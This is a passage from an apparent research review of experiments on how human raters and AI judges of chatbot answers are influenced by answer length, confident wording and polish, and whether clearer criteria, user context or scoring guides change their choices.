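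The ratings usually quoted from this study are 1206 for a long answer with several minor errors and 1096 for a short, correct one, which correspond to the flawed answer winning 65% of the time. Both ratings come from GPT-4, so they are evidence about an AI judge, not about people. The crowd raters also favored the flawed answer, by 1032 to 970, which corresponds to a 59% win rate. The experts showed no preference, at 1024 to 1029. The experts' ratings are rough, because 200 comparisons leave only about 33 for each version, and a gap of a few dozen points could easily be chance.

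Both groups of people disliked short answers to about the same degree. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by 121 points with the crowd and 133 with the experts. But several major errors lowered a long answer's score by 270 points with the experts and only 66 with the crowd, so the crowd penalized brevity more than serious errors. Raters could have spotted these errors without research. One answer about dealing with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing.

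People who read this answer properly probably would not have thought it nearly as good as a sensible one. Many crowd raters were probably saving effort, although the website made them wait 20 seconds before submitting. Their agreement with the experts was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Careless clicking pulls all the ratings towards 1000, which helps to explain why the crowd's scores are so close together. Hurried raters can still see how long an answer is, which may be why length mattered more to the crowd than major errors did. Careless clicking does not explain that difference, since random choices would shrink both effects alike.

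Raters who preferred the longer answer were not always mistaken. A 50-word answer has room for less detail, and Wu and Aji point out that "level of detail" was one of their criteria. The minor errors in their test answers were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. A rater might have noticed that a full, practical answer named a meditation teacher who did not exist and still preferred it to a correct answer with little detail. Raters had no instructions on how to weigh detail against accuracy.

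The researchers then asked separately about accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, GPT-4 rated the short correct answers well above the long ones with several minor errors, 1158 to 993, but the crowd still rated the long answers higher, 1036 to 963. Asking specifically about accuracy did not remove the influence of length, just as a definite question had not removed the influence of assertiveness.

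AI judges have changed since 2023, and they now differ in their preference for length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five of them on 50 pairs in which the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts. Three favoured the longer answer, and a Claude model leaned slightly towards the shorter.

### Longer texts with nothing added

Making a text longer without making it better takes care. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used rewriting to make the shorter of two legal answers the longer one, and acknowledges that this may also have changed their quality. The cleanest test of length is an experiment from outside AI on peer reviews, the reports researchers write on each other's papers.

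Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, chose ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, and padded them by hand. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the abstract of the paper under review, and wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers as sentences. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They randomly assigned 458 people who had reviewed or overseen reviews for the conference to judge either the original or the padded version of one review, with access to the paper it discussed.

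The original answers scored an average of 3.73 out of 7, and the padded versions 4.29. If we pick one reader of each version at random, the padded version has the higher score 64% of the time, counting ties as half. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. Since the extra words added no information and readers were randomly assigned to a version, there is little doubt that length caused the difference.

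Padding also raised the scores for specific qualities, which people rated on five-point scales. The score for whether the review covered everything it should rose most, by 0.83 points. Scores rose by 0.37 for whether the feedback was constructive, 0.31 for whether the review supported its claims, and 0.25 for whether the reviewer understood the paper, although copying out a paper's abstract shows no understanding of it. Rating each quality separately therefore did not protect these judges from the effect of padding, even though they knew the field far better than most raters of AI answers know the subjects they judge.

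Each person saw only one version, so the experiment doesn't show how length affects scores when versions are compared side by side. Hsee's work on evaluability suggests that length should matter more when a rater sees a long and a short answer together, but the padding in a review might be easier to notice next to the original. The participants were also volunteers with nothing at stake, and they might have read more carefully if their scores had affected the reviewers' reputations.

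Studies of school essays are older and more numerous, but they show less about cause. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, analysed 2,389 essays that German and Swiss students had written in English in half an hour. Trained examiners scored them from 0 to 5. English proficiency and background factors such as gender and general ability accounted for 38% of the variation in scores. Adding word count raised this to 62%. The examiners may have been rewarding length, or the longer essays may have been better in ways that the proficiency measure did not capture, since it included grades, reading and listening but no direct test of writing.

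An experiment by the same researchers found the opposite. They chose 45 essays so that short, medium and long ones had the same mix of examiners' scores, and asked 84 trainee teachers to mark nine each. The trainees gave the short essays 3.11 on average and the long ones 2.70. The researchers report this as d = 0.94, which is large by the usual conventions, though the difference is only 0.4 points on the marking scale. The effect was clearest for weak essays.

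This does not cancel the result on peer reviews, because nobody altered the essays. The researchers selected them using the examiners' scores, which may be biased towards length. If they are, a long essay that received a 2 must be worse in other respects than a short essay with the same score, because it got some of its marks for length. A marker who ignored length would then score the long essay lower, as the trainees did. Fleckenstein and colleagues discuss this reading but think it more likely that the trainees undervalued length, arguing that inexperienced teachers are unlikely to be less biased than trained examiners. That is not a safe assumption, because two earlier comparisons that they cite found a slightly stronger link between length and scores among experienced examiners than among novices.

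The best evidence on length in AI answers is an experiment by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 179 people questions with an AI system's answers and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The answer to a given question stayed the same, but the explanation varied. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the longest explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for the short ones. In the briefest form, the system gave only its answer and how sure it was.

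Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With long explanations, the chance that a person gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one was 54%, compared with 57% with no explanation and 50% for guessing. The longer explanations did contain more reasons, but most participants knew too little about the subjects to use them and were reassured by the extra text anyway.

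### Confident wording in later experiments

Steyvers and colleagues varied tone in the same experiment. Explanations began with a statement that the system was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, and this strongly affected how likely participants thought the answer was to be correct. Participants had little other evidence to judge by, and for some questions the researchers had told them not to look up the answer.

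It is hard to call this a mistake, since the confidence heuristic is often sensible. The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. When they kept only the cases in which the wording matched this measure, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, come closest to repeating the finding on missed errors. They showed each of 800 people a picture of a social situation and an AI system's verdict, with reasons, on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They planted a flaw in three of the four kinds of explanation: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. They changed the tone by swapping individual words, such as "might" for "definitely", which alters the content far less than telling a model to be assertive.

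People reported a factual or logical error in the reasoning 50.4% of the time when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. These averages evidently include the sound explanations, because people reported an error in 39% to 69% of flawed explanations, depending on the type of flaw, and in 15.5% of sound ones. Confident wording may have made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, as well as less likely to notice one. Either effect would leave a developer who relies on raters with fewer mistakes flagged.

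When only the wording changed, people reported fewer errors in confident reasoning, but tone made almost no difference to how far they agreed with the verdict or whether they would trust the system with similar judgements. The 2023 study, by contrast, found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found a small effect in *When Should I Trust This?*, the largest of the later experiments. They showed 5,151 American adults a single screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Many screenshots included a sign of high or low confidence, usually a label or percentage below the answer, but in one condition a phrase in the answer itself, such as a remark that plant experts agree.

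In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, people rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale. Answers marked as high in confidence averaged 3.77, and those marked as low averaged 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so confidence influenced ratings about as much as correctness did, mainly because correctness had so little effect. The type of indicator no longer affected trust once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, but raters of AI answers seldom get that information.

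The later experiments support the claim that confidence affects judgements of accuracy, even when a question has a definite answer. They offer less support for the claim that people prefer confident answers overall, because none had participants choose the better of two answers. None of them repeated the 2023 design with the strongest current systems either. If those systems make fewer and subtler mistakes, tone could have more effect on whether people notice each one, but mislead people less often.

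### Polish

The evidence that raters reward polish is weaker than the evidence on length and confidence, partly because "polish" covers several things. Wu and Aji's results on language errors are mixed. Broken grammar lowered the score of a correct 100-word answer by 76 points with crowd raters, slightly more than several major factual errors did. It lowered the score by 54 points with experts, far less than the factual errors did, and by 711 points with GPT-4. Even when asked about language alone, the experts rated answers with broken grammar only slightly below fluent answers with major factual errors (992 to 1010).

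Teachers seem to be stricter about language mistakes. Fleckenstein and colleagues review several studies in which mistakes in spelling, grammar or punctuation lowered essay marks, including one in which trainee teachers were explicitly told to grade only content. In another, the mistakes lowered marks even on criteria that concerned only content. Padding in peer reviews similarly affected scores for specific qualities to which it was irrelevant. But teachers spend much of their working lives correcting language, so they may find mistakes harder to ignore than other people do.

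None of these studies covers what developers usually mean by polish in an AI answer, such as headings, bullet points and smooth phrasing. AI systems already wrote almost faultless English in 2023, when Hosking and colleagues found grammar or spelling errors in under 2% of each model's answers. Planting mistakes in such answers shows how much raters penalise bad language, but it gives little evidence of whether they would prefer one fluent answer to another because it has headings.

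## Experiments that change how clearly the criterion is specified

Researchers can also keep the answers the same and change what raters know about the task. If raters fall back on length and polish because nobody has told them what "better" means, telling them should reduce the effect of those features on their ratings. Only a few experiments have tried this with people, and in most of them something else changed along with the criterion.

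### Telling raters about the user

Malaviya and colleagues, who supplied the question about coffee, first estimated how common such questions are. They took 3,580 queries from five collections that researchers use to test AI systems and had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort them by type. A query could belong to more than one type.

| Type of query | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 76% | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? |
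| Closed-ended | 27% | What is the capital of France? |
| Subjective | 19% | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? |
| Incomplete | 18% | What is the best team in the league? |
| Ambiguous | 2% | What is a transformer? |

Raters can have a standard even for a query with many acceptable answers, so the three-quarters figure doesn't measure how often they lack one. Many different summaries of work on mRNAs would be acceptable, for example, but one that gets the biology wrong is plainly worse. In a separate check, three AI models each labelled whether a query needed more context before anyone could answer it usefully, and all three labels were "yes" for 1,881 of the queries, or 53%. Both figures are rough because they depend on AI models' judgements.

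For each of the 1,881 queries, the researchers had AI models write up to ten follow-up questions with possible answers. If someone wanted help with a first pumpkin pie, the questions might cover dietary restrictions, the number of guests and the time available. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question to describe a single imaginary user. People who checked a sample judged about three-quarters of the questions to be important.

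The main experiment with human raters had three conditions. In the first, the standard one, two AI systems answered the bare query, and raters saw only the query and the two responses. In the second, the systems still answered the bare query, but raters also saw follow-up questions and the answers to them. In the third, both the systems and the raters had this context. The researchers compared three pairs of AI systems on 100 queries per condition, and three raters judged each comparison, for a total of 2,700 ratings. They assigned raters to queries and conditions at random.

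They measured agreement on each query as the share of raters who gave the most popular verdict, which could be either answer or a tie.

| Systems compared | No context | Context for raters only | Context for raters and systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

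Agreement rose in all six comparisons with the standard condition, but only the rise from 66.0% to 74.7% was statistically significant. In that comparison, the answers had changed as well as the raters' information, so the middle column is a better test of what raters do with a clearer criterion. None of its three gains was significant on its own, but because agreement rose in all three, the context probably helped a little.

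Agreement was also low throughout. The observed figures run from 66% to 76%, but three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75% on this measure, because they would all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise. If they were as likely to call a tie as to pick either answer, the average would be 63%.

Even a large rise in agreement would not show that raters had become more accurate. When *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified a scoring guide for AI judges of text summaries, the judges agreed with one another more, but their scores came no closer to those of human experts.

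Malaviya and colleagues also report that context about the user can reverse which system wins. Without context, human raters preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o on 49% of queries and GPT-4o on 40%. When only the raters received the context, the figures were almost the same, 51% and 41%. The order reversed, to 33% and 53%, when the AI systems received it too. A comparison of Gemma and Jamba showed the same pattern. So for human raters the reversals came from the new answers the systems wrote with the context, presumably because some systems used it better than others.

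In the comparison of Claude and Llama, ties rose from 4% to 18% when raters saw the context, and Claude's lead shrank from 21 points to 9. Raters without the context may have preferred Claude's answers for qualities the imaginary user didn't particularly need. With at most 100 queries in each condition, the change could also be partly due to chance.

### Why the raters' reasons changed

The most direct evidence on surface cues comes from the reasons raters wrote, which GPT-4o sorted into surface reasons, such as style, tone, clarity and length, and content reasons, such as relevance and correctness. The share of surface reasons was 5 to 7 percentage points lower when raters had context. Malaviya and colleagues conclude that context can help people avoid relying on surface features. This is plausible, but the experiment allows several other explanations.

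Raters with context also had to mark whether each of the two AI answers satisfied each follow-up answer before giving an overall preference, while raters in the standard condition went straight to the overall choice. With an average of about nine follow-up answers per query, the checklist required some eighteen small judgements. Filling in a checklist makes people read both AI answers more closely, as Hosking and colleagues' error list may have done, and gives them something other than style to write about. A checklist about something irrelevant to the user might have had part of the same effect.

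The way reasons were sorted could by itself have lowered the share of surface reasons, because one of the content categories was whether an answer fitted the context. Raters without context could not give that reason. Suppose raters in the standard condition give 40 surface reasons and 60 content reasons. If raters with context give the same 100 reasons plus 15 about fit, the surface share drops from 40% to 35%, although raters care about style as much as before.

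A preference for length could also be recorded as a content reason, since those reasons included "completeness" and "level of detail". A rater who likes long answers is more likely to write "more thorough" than "longer". Some of the follow-up questions also asked how long or detailed the answer should be. If the imaginary user wanted extensive detail, a rater could rightly choose the longer answer for that reason, and GPT-4o would classify that reason as fitting the context. The change in category would not mean that length had less influence on the choice.

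Finally, Chen and colleagues' work suggests that the reason a rater writes down may not be what caused the choice. The written reasons are therefore fair evidence that context changes how people explain their choices, but weak evidence that it changes the choices themselves. A more direct measure of the effect on choices is how often raters choose the longer or more heavily formatted answer with and without context.

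### Lawyers with and without a scoring guide

When raters are unsure how to weigh several standards, extra facts about the user don't help, and the usual remedy is a scoring guide. *JudgmentBench* tested such guides with 51 practising lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience. They judged AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as summarising a credit agreement or finding the weaknesses in an opponent's motion.

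To get a standard of quality independent of both rating methods, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision, completeness and nuance. On some tasks, a lawyer scored one answer from each level separately, using a guide that legal experts had written for that task. On other tasks, the lawyer saw the answers two at a time and picked the better one, with no guide and no option to call a tie. Each method produced just over 1,500 judgements.

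Direct comparison came much closer to the intended order than the scoring guides did. The researchers pooled the lawyers' judgements on each task, ranked the three levels, and correlated that ranking with the intended one. The average correlation was 0.908 for direct comparison and 0.150 for the scoring guides. Direct comparison was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement compared with 4.7.

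The gap between individual judgements was much smaller. A lawyer comparing two answers chose the one from the higher level 67% of the time. With the guides, the higher-level answer got the better score 54% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%.

Pooling explains how 67% can produce a correlation of 0.908. An average of 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If 17 people each have an independent 67% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. The high correlation therefore means that a sizeable group of lawyers leaned the intended way on most tasks. The 67% matters more for a developer who collects only a few ratings per pair.

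The two methods differed in more than the guide, so these results don't establish that writing the criterion down makes ratings worse. Lawyers with a guide saw one answer at a time, while lawyers without one saw two together. Hsee found that this difference alone can reverse a preference. To separate the two effects, some lawyers would need to use the guide on pairs, and others to give single answers an overall score without it.

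These guides may also have been too coarse. In about three-quarters of comparisons on a single item, answers from different levels received the same number of points. The researchers checked five of the guides and found that 80% of the items matched one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. If an item awards a point for mentioning a clause, a bare mention scores the same as a lawyer-like analysis. Guides that graded depth of analysis might have done better.

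The case for trusting the lawyers' overall judgement has a different weakness. Claude had made the better answers longer, and an "excellent" answer was typically about twice as long as an "intermediate" one. In 99.3% of the pairs, the longer answer was also from the higher level, so always picking the longer one would have matched the intended order far better than the lawyers did. The lawyers were clearly not following that rule, but the test could not distinguish good legal judgement from a moderate preference for length.

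### Reversing the difference in length

The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which 12 of the lawyers returned and made 300 more comparisons. Each one repeated a pair that the lawyer had judged before, with the "excellent" answer unchanged. Claude wrote a new version of the weaker answer, at the same quality setting but with a longer target length:

target length = 2 × (length of excellent answer) − (length of original weaker answer)

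If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target for the new version of the weaker answer would be 2,000 words. This would make it 500 words longer than the excellent answer instead of 500 words shorter.

Lawyers had chosen the excellent answer in 70.3% of these pairs the first time. After the reversal they chose it in 43.7%. To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, *JudgmentBench* uses a simple model in which L is the part that goes with length and Q is everything else:

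- before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703
- after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Subtracting one line from the other gives L = 0.133, and adding them gives Q = 0.070. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 percentage points of advantage over chance, or about 66%. The 95% confidence interval for that share is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

The calculation assumes that rewriting changed only length. An AI system given 2,000 words instead of 1,000 may well add useful analysis, and then part of L would be a sensible response to a better answer. If it added padding that annoyed the lawyers, the model would understate the influence of length. The researchers warn against calling the 66% a bias, since good legal work often needs space to cover exceptions and alternative readings.

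In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the higher-level answer 64% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 66% when it was largest. If they relied on length, they seem to have responded to which answer was longer, not to how much longer it was. Lawyers would choose this way if they treated the longer answer as more thorough without estimating how much it added.

The study gives developers little reason to drop scoring guides in general or to rely on experts' overall impressions without controlling for length. It does show that experience gives limited protection, since lawyers with at least 20 years in practice chose the higher-level answer only 56% of the time in direct comparisons, less often than any group with less experience. They may have been less impressed by length or less attentive, and the data do not show which.

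Two companies with a stake in how people evaluate AI supported the work. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, supplied the tasks and the scoring guides. Snorkel AI, a data-labelling company, recruited and paid 40 of the 51 lawyers. Each company also has an employee among the authors. Harvey's guides performed poorly, so the company's interests are unlikely to have shaped that result, but other researchers should repeat the comparison with guides from another source.

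### The same answers judged singly and in pairs

*JudgmentBench* changed the guide and the format together, so it doesn't show the effect of the format alone. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) changed only the format. The researchers gave 33 graduate students in computer science 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published rating data. The students rated each answer singly, from 1 to 5, and at another time compared the same answers in pairs. They were told to judge "quality", which the researchers deliberately left undefined so that the students could interpret it for themselves.

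Dsouza and Kovatchev found that two students agreed with each other about equally well whether they compared answers directly or rated each one separately. The students gave the same preference for 59% of pairs in direct comparisons, and for 54% when the researchers inferred preferences from the ratings. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.40 and 0.38. The researchers found no evidence for developers' common assumption that people find it easier to compare answers reliably than to score them.

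If the format makes so little difference to reliability, the scoring guides in *JudgmentBench* may have performed poorly more because of the guides themselves than because raters saw answers one at a time. This inference is shaky because the reliability result measures agreement among students judging chatbot replies, while *JudgmentBench* tested whether lawyers judging legal work could find an intended order.

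The students' individual choices changed a good deal between formats. A student's two verdicts on the same pair matched only 60% of the time, hardly more often than the verdicts of two different students within one format. The students also tended to disagree with each other about different items in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two students' scores were at least three points apart, which happened for 10% of single ratings and 13% of comparisons. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two unrelated sets of these sizes would overlap by about 0.11, so a few items seem to be difficult in either format, but most were difficult in only one.

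Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things, which fits Slovic's account of constructed preferences. However, no student did the same task twice in the same format. People asked to judge undefined "quality" might contradict themselves just as often if they repeated the task in the same format on another day. Without that baseline, the study shows that the ratings are unstable, but not how much of the instability comes from the format. Dsouza and Kovatchev also did not examine whether either format made students favour longer answers.

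### Good and bad scoring guides

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a small experiment that changed the stated criterion while keeping the answers, raters and format the same. Two experienced raters compared 100 pairs of answers under two scoring guides. For each request, people had written one guide and Google's Gemini had written the other. The guides broke the request into yes-or-no checks. For a walking tour for elderly people, for example, a good guide would check for rest breaks, although the request doesn't mention them.

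Raters chose the correct answer 92% of the time with the human-written guides and 61% of the time, not far above chance, with the AI-written ones. The pairs came from a collection of 1,147 that the researchers had deliberately made hard. In many of them, the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. A good guide apparently enabled raters to resist these surface cues in nearly every case.

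The bad guides omitted things, and at least one also favoured the wrong answer. When a user asked for a sexualised description of a real person, the human-written guide listed refusal as a criterion, while the AI-written one listed vivid detail. Writing a criterion down makes raters more likely to follow it, whether or not it is the right one. School examiners have the same problem. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, use two guides that other researchers had produced for the same set of student essays. One includes a score for the conventions of written English, and the other includes an instruction to ignore them.

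Zhang and colleagues did not test raters without a guide, which limits what can be concluded from their result about an unsettled criterion. Without a guide, raters might have scored 50% or 85%. If they had scored 85%, the AI-written guides would have done harm and the human-written ones would have added little. The 92% also partly measures how far one group of people agrees with another, because human preferences determined which answer counted as correct and people wrote the better guides. Both raters also judged the same pairs under both guides, so they may have remembered some of the pairs.

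It is also hard to call this an effect of clarity, because raters learn from a list of checks where to look as well as what to aim for, which makes checking easier. A rater might know that a tour for elderly people should be manageable and still not think to look for rest breaks. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Wu and Quinn in which naming tools and giving concrete examples improved accuracy specifically for raters who lacked relevant knowledge. This suggests that detailed instructions work partly by supplying knowledge, and would help even if everyone already agreed on the criterion.

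Giving AI judges a general list of criteria can make very little difference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI models ranked answers to medical questions, once with five written criteria and once on overall quality alone. The two sets of rankings put pairs of answers in the same order 91.5% of the time. The models' bias towards their own answers also barely changed, at 1.22 places in the ranking with the criteria and 1.26 without. AI judges may already apply similar criteria when none are stated, which may not be true of people. Still, judges given explicit criteria can keep a bias that the criteria don't cover.

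### What an adequate test would hold fixed

None of these experiments compared how often people choose the longer or more polished answer when the criterion is vague and when it is clear, with everything else the same. In such a test, every rater would see the same pairs of answers in the same format, with the same time limit and fact-checking tools. Researchers would randomly choose which raters learned the criterion. The other raters would need a comparable task, such as a checklist of equal length about features that don't matter to the user, so that both groups read the answers equally closely. *Agreement Without Alignment* used this kind of control for AI judges, comparing the clarified guide with one that contained random clauses.

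The choice of answer pairs matters as much as the instructions to raters. Length and quality were almost perfectly correlated in *JudgmentBench*, and *RubricBench* favoured pairs whose surface features were misleading. In an adequate test, the longer answer would be better in half the pairs and worse in the other half, as judged independently by people who know the criterion and have time to check. A rater who followed the criterion perfectly would then choose the longer answer half the time. If raters with a vague criterion chose it 60% of the time and raters with a clear one 50%, the ten-point difference would show how much clarity reduced reliance on length. The same comparison would work for headings or a confident tone.

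The test would be stronger if it used the same pair of answers with different users. With the short answer about coffee that warns about blood pressure and the long one about antioxidants, some raters would learn that the user has high blood pressure, and others that the user is healthy and wants to write an essay on the chemistry of coffee. If raters choose the short answer for the first user and the long one for the second, they are using the criterion. If most raters in both groups choose the long answer, its length or polish is probably influencing them.

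The experiment would have to vary how hard it is to check whether an answer meets the criterion, separately from how clearly the criterion is specified. In some pairs the rater could see at once which answer met the criterion, and in others finding out would take research. This would separate raters who don't know what to look for from those who know but can't easily find it, and would help distinguish attribute substitution from constructed preference. Some raters would also judge the same pairs twice under identical instructions, to supply the baseline that Dsouza and Kovatchev lacked.

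Such an experiment would need about 1,500 independent judgements per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 55% in how often raters choose the longer answer. Malaviya and colleagues collected 900 per condition, three for each query, so even with a direct measure of length their study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

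## Patterns and repeated ratings in existing preference data

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the next best evidence is the ratings people have already given. Public collections contain tens of thousands of ratings and resemble developers' training data more closely than most laboratory tasks do. But nobody assigned answer length at random, and analysts can adjust only for measured differences between answers.

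### Ratings with no guidelines

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) suits the question especially well because its organisers wanted people's own views and deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and asked them to chat with AI systems and rate the answers.

Of these people, 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with 21 AI models, writing their own prompts. Up to four models answered the first prompt, and the participant rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not display the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers to rate at every later turn. Participants also chose whether each conversation would be about anything they liked, about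 their values, or about something controversial in their community or country.

Raters in PRISM were also the users, so they didn't have to guess why someone else had asked a question. They still had to decide what mattered in an answer, and how much. In a survey before the conversations, they agreed that answers should be factual and informative, rating the importance of this at 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed widely about whether an AI system should reflect their own values, which received an average rating of 54.

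Kirk and colleagues tried to keep length from influencing the ratings by telling the models to use no more than 50 words. The answers only roughly kept to this limit, and longer ones still scored higher, even within this narrow range. Numbered lists and a closing question also raised scores, while refusals lowered them. Together, all the features the researchers examined accounted for only 6% of the variation in scores.

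### Length and higher scores

Chen and colleagues made a more careful analysis of the same data, using 29,347 ratings of answers to opening prompts. The median answer had 57 words. They measured twelve features of each answer with simple software and estimated how much each one contributed to the score:

score = conversation effect + (weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …) + model effect + position effect + error

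With the conversation effect, the analysis compares only answers that the same person rated for the same prompt. A generous rater who happens to ask questions that need long answers therefore can't create a link between length and scores. The model effect controls for the possibility that some models are generally both wordier and better. The position effect controls for where the answer appeared on the screen.

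Length had the largest weight of the twelve features. The table gives the change in score when each of several features increases by one standard deviation and the others are held constant.

| Feature | How the software measured it | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words, on a logarithmic scale | +5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity in meaning between answer and prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | Count of list items, headings and bold lines | +1.93 |
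| Coherence | Absence of cut-off endings, repetition and invented dialogue | +1.58 |
| Caution | Count of warnings and safety phrases | +0.05 |
| Informational density | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Refusal | Count of phrases such as "As an AI" or "I cannot provide" | −2.14 |

A participant's scores for the answers to one prompt typically spanned 52 points, so an influence of 5.56 points is modest. Model identity and screen position accounted for 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%. Length was the strongest feature, but it was far from determining the ratings.

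Chen and colleagues also examined the ratings participants gave their favourite opening answer after each conversation. Participants rated it on seven qualities, including how "factual and informative" it was. Answers scored higher on this quality the more they exceeded their rivals in length, with a standardised coefficient of 0.09. The coefficient for informational density was 0.01. When the researchers used the answer's own length and density instead of its advantage over its rivals, the coefficients were 0.16 and 0.00.

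These measures are too crude to show that people mistook length for accuracy. "Factual and informative" combines two qualities, and an 80-word answer usually is more informative than a 40-word one. The density measure counts a name or a date as information, but not a correct explanation of how caffeine keeps people awake. It is also a rate per 100 words, so an answer twice as long as another with the same density contains twice as many names and numbers. A participant who noticed that would be right to call the longer answer more informative.

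The larger gap in PRISM is that nobody checked whether the answers were true. In the lens model's terms, the dataset contains the cues and people's judgements but not the quality they were judging. Researchers therefore can't use it to calculate how well length predicted accuracy, or whether participants relied on length too much.

In the later turns, both answers came from the same model and differed only through randomness in its writing, which makes the comparison stricter. The longer answer still tended to score higher, by 1.84 points per standard deviation. Chen and colleagues used the weights from the opening turns to predict which of two such answers a participant preferred, and were right 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in quality between models can't explain this result, though the longer of a model's two answers may still be the more complete one.

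### Controversial conversations

If people fall back on length when they have no settled criterion, length should matter most where the criterion is least settled. Controversial subjects are a reasonable test, since people disagree about whether an AI system should take a side, lay out the arguments or decline to comment. Chen and colleagues found that length carried 1.68 points more weight in controversial conversations than in unguided ones, and 0.96 points more in conversations about values. Relevance to the prompt carried 1.43 points less weight in controversial conversations.

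The hypothesis predicts this, but a fair answer to a controversial question may also need more words. Describing the main positions on abortion takes more sentences than naming the capital of France, and participants did see longer answers as covering more viewpoints. Short answers to controversial prompts may also be evasive more often. The analysis adjusts for refusals by searching for set phrases, which will miss vague answers that contain no apology.

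In the same analysis, the weight on length also rose with the length of the participant's prompt, by 1.38 points per standard deviation. This fits the hypothesis less well, because participants usually specify more of what they want in a longer prompt and so should rely less on length to judge the answers. The obvious explanation is that they also ask for more in longer prompts, so a short answer is more likely to leave something out. A similar explanation could apply to the controversial conversations.

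The difference between conversation types is also small compared with the weight of length. That weight averaged 5.56 points across all conversations, so length must have counted for several points even in unguided ones, where people asked for recipes and travel advice. Even if an unsettled criterion increases the influence of length, it probably isn't the main source of that influence in PRISM.

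### People who ask for shorter answers

Some people also have real preferences about length. Chen and colleagues measured how closely participants' written comments about length matched their ratings. They scored each participant by the share of their other conversations in which they asked for shorter answers, minus the share in which they asked for longer ones. Going from 0 to 1 on this score lowered the weight on length by 6.16 points. On this estimate, someone who asked for shorter answers every time would give longer answers no advantage.

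The link remained when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so people weren't only explaining ratings they had just given. However, comments about length showed no clear link with the ratings in the same conversation. This may be because people comment on the answers they chose, and someone may choose a long answer for its content and then complain about its length.

The comments cover a minority of participants. The software detected requests for shorter answers from 7% of them and for longer ones from 24%, and an independent coder's check suggested that it missed about four-fifths of such requests. But the ratings also point to lasting differences between people. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across individuals. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers, other things being equal.

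For these people, and for those who asked for more detail, length is part of the criterion. A rater who dislikes long answers and marks them down is applying a standard they can state. Other raters may still use length as a stand-in. Participants who cared more about answers being factual gave length about as much weight as other participants did, so there is no sign that caring about facts reduced its influence. That test was weak because nearly everyone said they cared about facts.

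### Researchers judging long answers

Ratings by scientists show a different pattern. On the platform *SciArena* (2025), researchers ask questions about the scientific literature, see two long AI-written answers side by side, and vote for the one they prefer. Hou and colleagues analysed 12,249 of these comparisons, covering 23 models, after removing ties and pairs in which both answers were bad. Both models in each pair received the same retrieved documents.

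An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival was 1.2 percentage points less likely to win. This could easily be chance, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.4 to +1.0, so any preference for longer answers is probably small. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 points less likely to win. The researchers who rated the answers preferred those that cited a wider range of sources (+1.8 points) and those with more content that the other lacked (+4.2 points). They seem to have treated long lists of references as clutter rather than a sign of scholarship, or at least to have disliked something that went with them.

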